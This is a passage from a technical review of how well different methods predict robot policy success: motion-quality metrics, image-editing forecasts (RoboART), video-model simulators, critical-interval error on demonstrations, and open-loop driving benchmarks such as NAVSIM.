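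With six policies, a randomly chosen one would lead in about 17 of the 104 comparisons, so the most successful policy led about twice as often as expected by chance. The comparisons also overlap heavily. Three of the measures are path lengths that correlate with each other at 0.95 or higher, and two are kinds of jerk that correlate at 0.96. A policy that moves smoothly or takes short paths therefore wins several comparisons at once.

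Individual cases show more convincingly that policies with similar success rates can move very differently, which matters to anyone standing near the robot. When packing a box, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of rollouts and ACT in 48%, a difference within the margin of error. But π0.5's hand travelled 4.6 metres on average, compared with 1.7 metres for ACT's, and its movements had four times as much jerk. When stacking two blocks, GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 4% of rollouts and another policy in 6%, but GR00T's arms hit each other or themselves 23.6 times per rollout, compared with 2 times per rollout for the other policy's.

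Smoothness is harder to interpret. ACT moved the hand with less jerk than the human demonstrators on all eight tasks, even though it succeeded in between 8% and 48% of rollouts and the demonstrators had completed the tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to learned policies smoothing their actions, while people steering a robot make frequent small corrections. Low jerk therefore doesn't prove good control, because an arm that never moved would have no jerk. The comfort score for self-driving cars rewarded standing still for the same reason.

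The averages also include failed rollouts, since even policies that never succeeded have values. A failed rollout usually runs until time is up, which increases its duration and often its path length. That could explain much of the correlation of about −0.6 between completion time and success. To learn how a policy succeeds, one would have to calculate the measures for its successful rollouts alone.

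*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli et al., 2026) also logs specific mistakes, such as grasping the wrong object, dropping something or hitting an obstacle. In one rollout counted as a success, the robot first dropped a milk jug short of the bin. It also put an orange in the bin that it should have left alone, which the success condition did not cover. Putting the orange in the bin is a more useful clue than a jerky movement because it suggests that the policy may not be choosing objects according to the instruction, which a directional test could confirm.

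Their 120 simulated tasks also show that smoothness can be only weakly related to success. GR00T N1.6 moved most smoothly of the five policies on average but succeeded in only 7.2% of rollouts, while π0.5 had the highest success rate, at 28.0%.

Yang and colleagues also propose a way to find out which conditions affect a policy most. They vary conditions such as the camera position and use the results to estimate

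*p*(condition | outcome) ∝ *p*(outcome | condition) · *p*(condition).

Suppose a tester moves the camera in half of a policy's rollouts, and the policy succeeds in 60% of rollouts with the usual camera position and 20% with a moved one. The usual position then accounts for 75% of the successes but only 50% of the rollouts, which shows that camera position affects success. The tester could make the same comparison for wrong-object grasps, and find conditions where the policy makes more mistakes even though it still completes the task.

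Neither benchmark tests whether a policy's manner in familiar conditions predicts its success in new ones. Wang and colleagues show that their measures still distinguish policies when objects' positions and angles vary more, but they measure manner and success in the same rollouts. Their benchmark could support a test of prediction in new conditions, though the test would need many more than six policies. Researchers could train policies on demonstrations with fixed object positions, record collisions, slips and jerk in that setting, then move the objects and check whether those measures predict success better than the original success rate does.

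## Can failures be forecast without running the robot in the new conditions?

Testing how a physical robot performs under blue light means fitting a blue lamp and running the policy perhaps 20 times, and each further change needs its own set of runs. Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 rollouts of this kind, covering two grasping policies and twelve changes, to find out whether they could have predicted the results from edited photographs.

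### Editing the photographs

The RoboART method starts with the first camera images from recorded demonstrations that the policy did not train on. For each change, the image-editing model Imagen 3 edits these images to follow a written request, such as adding a black bin at the edge of the mat. It produces four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects all four.

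The next step measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy. A policy converts an image *o* into an embedding φ(*o*), a list of numbers from which it works out the movement. The distance between an edited image *o* and a training image *o*′ is

1 − φ(*o*) · φ(*o*′) / (‖φ(*o*)‖ ‖φ(*o*′)‖),

which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. An image's anomaly score is its average distance from the few training images closest to it (five for one policy, ten for the other).

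RoboART also needs the policy's nominal success rate, *R*. It calculates the anomaly scores of *n* unedited images and sets a threshold τ at the score whose position, counting from the smallest, is (*n* + 1)*R* rounded up. Roughly a share 1 − *R* of ordinary images then lies above the threshold. For a changed condition, the anomaly rate α is the share of edited images above τ, and the forecast is

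predicted success rate = 1 − α.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary rollouts and there are 20 unedited images. Since 21 × 0.65 is 13.65, the threshold is the 14th smallest score, say 0.12. If 88 of 100 images edited to show a higher table score above 0.12, the forecast for that change is 12%. If 38 of 100 images with a person added do so, the forecast is 62%. (These image counts are invented, but both forecasts would be close to the real success rates given earlier.)

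The forecast for nominal conditions is correct by construction, even if the policy does not fail on the particular images above the threshold. For changed conditions, the method assumes that failures increase in step with unfamiliarity, an assumption the hardware rollouts tested.

The twelve changes were three colours of light, three colours of table mat, four added objects, a person and a different table height. The Spearman correlation between RoboART's predicted ranking of them and the actual ranking was 0.8 for a policy that combines learned movements with conventional motion planning, and 0.7 for a policy that outputs every movement itself. With only twelve changes, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. A correlation of 0.7 is still useful, because a nominal success rate cannot rank conditions at all. RoboART also predicts a success rate for each condition,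 with the average errors of 10 and 19 points mentioned earlier. An error of 19 points would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether a robot is good enough to use.

Using real images might not reduce these errors much. Majumdar and colleagues repeated the calculation with real images from the changed scenes and got correlations of 0.6 and 0.8, with average errors of 20 and 21 points. They used only a fifth as many images this time, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the results suggest that much of the error comes from treating unfamiliarity as failure.

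The researchers then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was forecast to do worst: blue light, a blue mat and a different table height. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often with other colours of light and mat. The extra demonstrations helped, but to show that the forecasts had picked the right conditions, the researchers would also have needed to train a copy of the policy on demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions.

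RoboART cannot detect a change that does not appear in the images, a limit Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge. If someone makes an object heavier without altering its appearance, the image, the embedding and the forecast stay the same. The bin-tucking robot described earlier failed every time after researchers redistributed the mass inside the bin, but RoboART would have given it the same forecast as under nominal conditions. RoboART also uses only the first image of a rollout, so it could miss problems that appear later.

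RoboART estimates whether a scene is new to the policy but doesn't check whether the policy's movement is correct, so it can also miss a wrong strategy in a scene that looks familiar. Suppose swapping two cups barely changes a policy's embedding, because the policy never had to encode which cup is where. The anomaly rate will then stay low, and RoboART will forecast success even if the policy always goes left.

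### Simulating the rollout

A physics simulator does produce the movement and its consequences. It also lets a developer change an object's mass directly, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest simulation for hidden changes of this kind. The best-known attempt to forecast real results this way is SimplerEnv. Li, Hsu and colleagues reported that policies' success in it correlated strongly with their success on real robots, and that it reproduced how sensitive the policies were to changes such as those in lighting and background. It can therefore rank both policies and conditions. The forecast presumably holds only for policies trained on real data, since Jiang and colleagues' tiny policies also scored highly after training in the simulator itself.

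Physics simulators take a lot of work to build because someone has to model every object and match the look of the real scene. Several groups use a video model instead. The model takes the current camera images and the policy's next planned movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the cycle repeats until the video is complete. A person or another model then judges the video.

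*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* applies this to two-armed robots with four cameras. The researchers fine-tuned Google's video model Veo 2 on robot data. To create a new condition, they edited the overhead camera's image and used a second version of Veo 2 to generate the other three views. They then built the same scenes on a real table to check the forecasts.

The video model ranked four kinds of change by how much they would harm the policy that did best in ordinary conditions. It predicted that small and large soft toys placed among the objects would do the least harm, a coloured cloth on the table would do more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would do the most. The predicted success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, and the MMRV was 6 points. With only four conditions, though, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at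 least that strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time.

The researchers also ranked five policies under each kind of change. The forecasts followed the real results closely for the cloth and the soft toys, but less well for unfamiliar objects, where all five policies had similarly low success rates. The predicted success rates were all lower than the real ones. A developer could correct for that by comparing a few forecasts with real rollouts, but the correction would apply to a new condition only if the model underestimated success there by a similar amount.

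The videos also showed how the policy failed. Instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm went for a more familiar banana. In a large share of the failures with unfamiliar objects, it likewise went for a more familiar object. A tester who watched the videos would learn about the policy's strategy as well as its success rate.

The researchers used the same system to search for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. Both failures happened again when the researchers recreated the scenes with a real robot and props. The system forecast these particular failures correctly, but a handful of examples does not show how often it raises a false alarm or misses a danger.

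### When the simulator is out of its depth

A video model learns from recordings, so new conditions can be out-of-distribution for it too. In the Veo videos, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The policy then responds to a scene that could not occur, and its next movements may take the video model further from its training data.

In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. They trained a video model on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table, putting utensils into one bin and rubbish into another. They used the model to evaluate four versions of π0.5 on that task and three on a reversed task, which swapped the two bins and was absent from the video model's training data. For each comparison, they started the real and simulated rollouts from the same 36 or 37 scenes.

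They ran the simulator in two ways. In the first, it received the movements recorded from the real robot and only had to generate the images. In the second, the policy chose its movements in response to the generated images:

| Source of the movements | Task | Pearson correlation | MMRV (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded from the real robot | Familiar to the simulator | 0.959 | 1.8 |
| Recorded from the real robot | New to the simulator | 0.962 | 2.2 |
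| Policy responding to generated images | Familiar to the simulator | 0.984 | 2.2 |
| Policy responding to generated images | New to the simulator | 0.870 | 17.1 |

The new task caused trouble only when the policy had to act on the simulator's images. Only that set-up can forecast anything, because the other requires the real rollout to have happened already.

Even the correlation of 0.870 overstates how well the forecasts work. For each policy, Tseng and colleagues scored how often it went for a suitable object, lifted it and put it in the right place, and they pooled all three rates in one correlation. Every policy did best at the first step and worst at the last, so a forecast can score well just by reflecting that order. We calculated that a forecast giving every policy the average real rates for the task would have a correlation of 0.79 on the familiar task and 0.74 on the new one, although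 it contains no information about which policy is better. An older video model, Cosmos-Predict 2.5, reached 0.871 on the new task, so SC3-Eval lost nearly all the advantage it had on the familiar task.

The reversed task was new to the simulator, but the three policies did about as well on it as the other four did on the familiar task. The experiment therefore shows how a simulator performs on a task new to it more than how well it forecasts failures in conditions new to the policy.

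SC3-Eval includes a partial safeguard. The same network can estimate the robot's movements from the generated images. The simulator averages ‖*a* − *â*‖, the difference between the commanded movement *a* and the estimate *â*, over a short stretch of video to measure how far the images have drifted from the commands, and it stops once the average passes a threshold. Stopping 5% of rollouts raised the correlation on the new task from 0.853 to 0.870. A stricter threshold raised it to 0.902 but lowered the correlation on the familiar task from 0.984 to 0.941, apparently because it cut off rollouts that would have succeeded. The check compares only the robot's movements, so it might not detect a cup that behaves impossibly while the arm moves as commanded.

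Besides ranking policies, Tseng and colleagues checked whether individual simulated rollouts ended the same way as the real ones. They classified each outcome as success or one of three types of failure. Averaged over these four categories, the simulated outcome matched the real one in 56% of cases. The figure was 80% for failures to lift an object but only 31% for failures to place it. Even two real rollouts from the same start would not always match. A simulator can therefore rank policies nearly correctly and still be unreliable at predicting what will go wrong in a particular scene.

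Failures are especially hard for video models to simulate because most recorded demonstrations succeed. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing video models followed the commanded movements less accurately in failed rollouts than in successful ones. It suggests that the models tend to generate something resembling success whatever the robot does. In one example, a cup stayed in mid-air after the gripper opened. A simulator with this tendency would overestimate success, the opposite of the error in the Veo study.

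To correct this, they altered the movements in successful demonstrations, for example by reopening the gripper after a grasp, and trained their model, HF-WM, to generate plausible videos of the results. They had no real videos of the altered movements, so they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the movements and obeying basic physics. By one measure of how well the video matched the commands, HF-WM's error was 0.328 for successes and 0.336 for failures. Without this training, the errors were 0.334 and 0.376.

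HF-WM's predictions match real results most closely. For six policies, each run in the same 90 sessions, the predicted success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, an MMRV of 0.2 points and an average error of 2.4 points, so HF-WM can both rank policies and estimate their success rates. But it received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of movements, apparently recorded on the real robot, which corresponds to the easier set-up in SC3-Eval. If a robot misses an object and then tries again, its recorded movements already reflect the miss. The test therefore shows that HF-WM can infer the result of known movements, which is only part of forecasting. Tu and colleagues also do not report separate results for unfamiliar conditions.

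### Measuring errors on demonstrations

Open-loop evaluation on recorded demonstrations takes much less work than running the robot. The usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the policy's proposed movements and the demonstrator's. Earlier driving tests showed that such comparisons can be misleading, but some versions work better than others.

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the ordinary average gives too much weight to moments that hardly matter. A robot moving a bottle can lift it high or low and still succeed, but it has to line up the gripper precisely to grasp the bottle. The researchers therefore have an AI agent watch each demonstration and mark the critical intervals, such as grasping or inserting an object. They calculate errors only in those intervals, after smoothing the policy's predictions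 and allowing for small differences in timing.

Across 27 simulated policies, this measure had a Spearman correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for the ordinary error. (Negative is better here, since a lower error should mean more success.) They also tested it in conditions absent from the policies' training data. The last two columns show how many points of success a developer would lose by choosing the policy with the lowest error instead of the one that performed best:

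| What was new | Correlation, ordinary error | Correlation, critical intervals | Points lost, ordinary error | Points lost, critical intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | −0.77 | −0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Background and table texture | −0.68 | −0.66 | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| The task itself | −0.36 | −0.69 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The measure ranked policies fairly well for new positions. It is less reliable when the appearance or the task changes, partly because many of the policies almost never succeeded in those tests. A simpler correction that adjusts only for the size of the movements had nearly the same correlation on new tasks (−0.67) and picked the best policy.

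These forecasts require expert demonstrations in the new conditions, so someone still has to set up the scene and steer the robot through the task, even though the policy does not have to run there. Huang and colleagues also compare their measure only with other error measures, so it is unclear whether it would beat the policies' nominal success rates. The 27 policies differed in size, design and amount of training, and nominal rates rank policies well when they differ in these ways.

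Their tests on a real arm covered four tasks, each with unfamiliar surroundings and with unfamiliar objects. The critical-interval error ranked the policies perfectly in four of the eight cases. The policies had trained on 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations of object and surroundings, so a developer might have predicted much of the order from the amount of training alone. The ranking was worst for unplugging a plug in unfamiliar surroundings, where policies with lower errors tended to do worse. Different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations for that task and for folding a towel, and a policy can have a large error just because its style of movement differs from that of the person in the recording.

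Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, searched more broadly for useful measurements and found few. Their robot, an arm with a five-fingered hand, had to unplug a network cable from one socket and plug it into another. They trained 281 policies of seven types, ran about 1,700 real trials and calculated 67 measurements from recorded demonstrations. They counted a measurement's correlation with success as reliable only if it passed a significance test adjusted for the number of comparisons and kept its sign when they removed any one policy.

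Five of the 67 measurements passed, and only for the insertion step among 21 policies of one type, iDP3. All five describe how short, direct and smooth the predicted path is, and they correlate so closely that they amount to one measurement. Their correlations with success ranged from −0.70 to −0.80, so policies with smoother, shorter paths succeeded more often. Jittery predictions made the hand hover and miss the socket. The standard measurement, error on held-out demonstrations, had a correlation of 0.08 with insertion across the same policies. No measurement predicted how often a policy would pick up the plug, perhaps because those failures begin at first contact, which a recording cannot reproduce.

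This is a ranking of policies within one family, in the conditions they trained for. Abbas and colleagues changed the conditions for some policies but did not test whether the measurements predicted the results. The effect of one change, a socket with less clearance, would have been hard to forecast from any recording of the original task. The iDP3 system inserted the plug in all 10 ordinary trials and in 9 of 10 with a different background, but a closely related version succeeded in 2 of 10 with the tighter socket.

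The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Abbas and colleagues sampled 50 evenly spaced moments from each demonstration. If Huang and colleagues are right, most of those moments would reveal little about success. None of the 67 measurements was restricted to critical intervals.

### Scoring a driver's plan

Driving researchers have also replaced average error with a measure of what matters. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners tested both on recordings and on Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark.

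The reported Spearman correlation between a planner's average distance from the human driver's path and its closed-loop driving score is −0.36. We calculate −0.14 from the values in the paper's table. With only seven planners, neither figure differs clearly from zero.

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark based on recordings, works differently. It takes the path a planner proposes for the next four seconds and checks what would happen if the car followed it while everyone else moved as they did in the recording. Each component of its score lies between 0 and 1:

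score = *N* · *A* · (5*T* + 2*C* + 5*E*)/12.

Here *N* scores the car on avoiding collisions that would be its fault, *A* on staying on the drivable area, *T* on keeping a safe time gap, *C* on comfort and *E* on progress along the route. Because *N* and *A* multiply everything else, a collision can cancel all the other points, much as it heavily reduces the score in a closed-loop test.

Across eight planners, the NAVSIM score correlated at 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score. NAVSIM's progress score alone correlated at 0.83, but its collision score correlated at only 0.45, probably because all eight planners scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on avoiding collisions. The ranks differed most for SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, road edges and safe gaps, and Wang and colleagues attribute its lower closed-loop rank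 to overly cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises more.

The Bench2Drive score of UniAD, one of the eight planners, was partly due to the benchmark's own controller. By our calculation, leaving UniAD out lowers the correlation only to 0.86. But among the five planners with the highest driving scores, the correlation is 0.6, so NAVSIM is less useful for choosing between good planners.

The comparison ranks policies but doesn't predict a policy's failure rate or the effect of any particular change. It also doesn't test unfamiliar conditions, because planners usually train on the same kinds of situations that appear in Bench2Drive.
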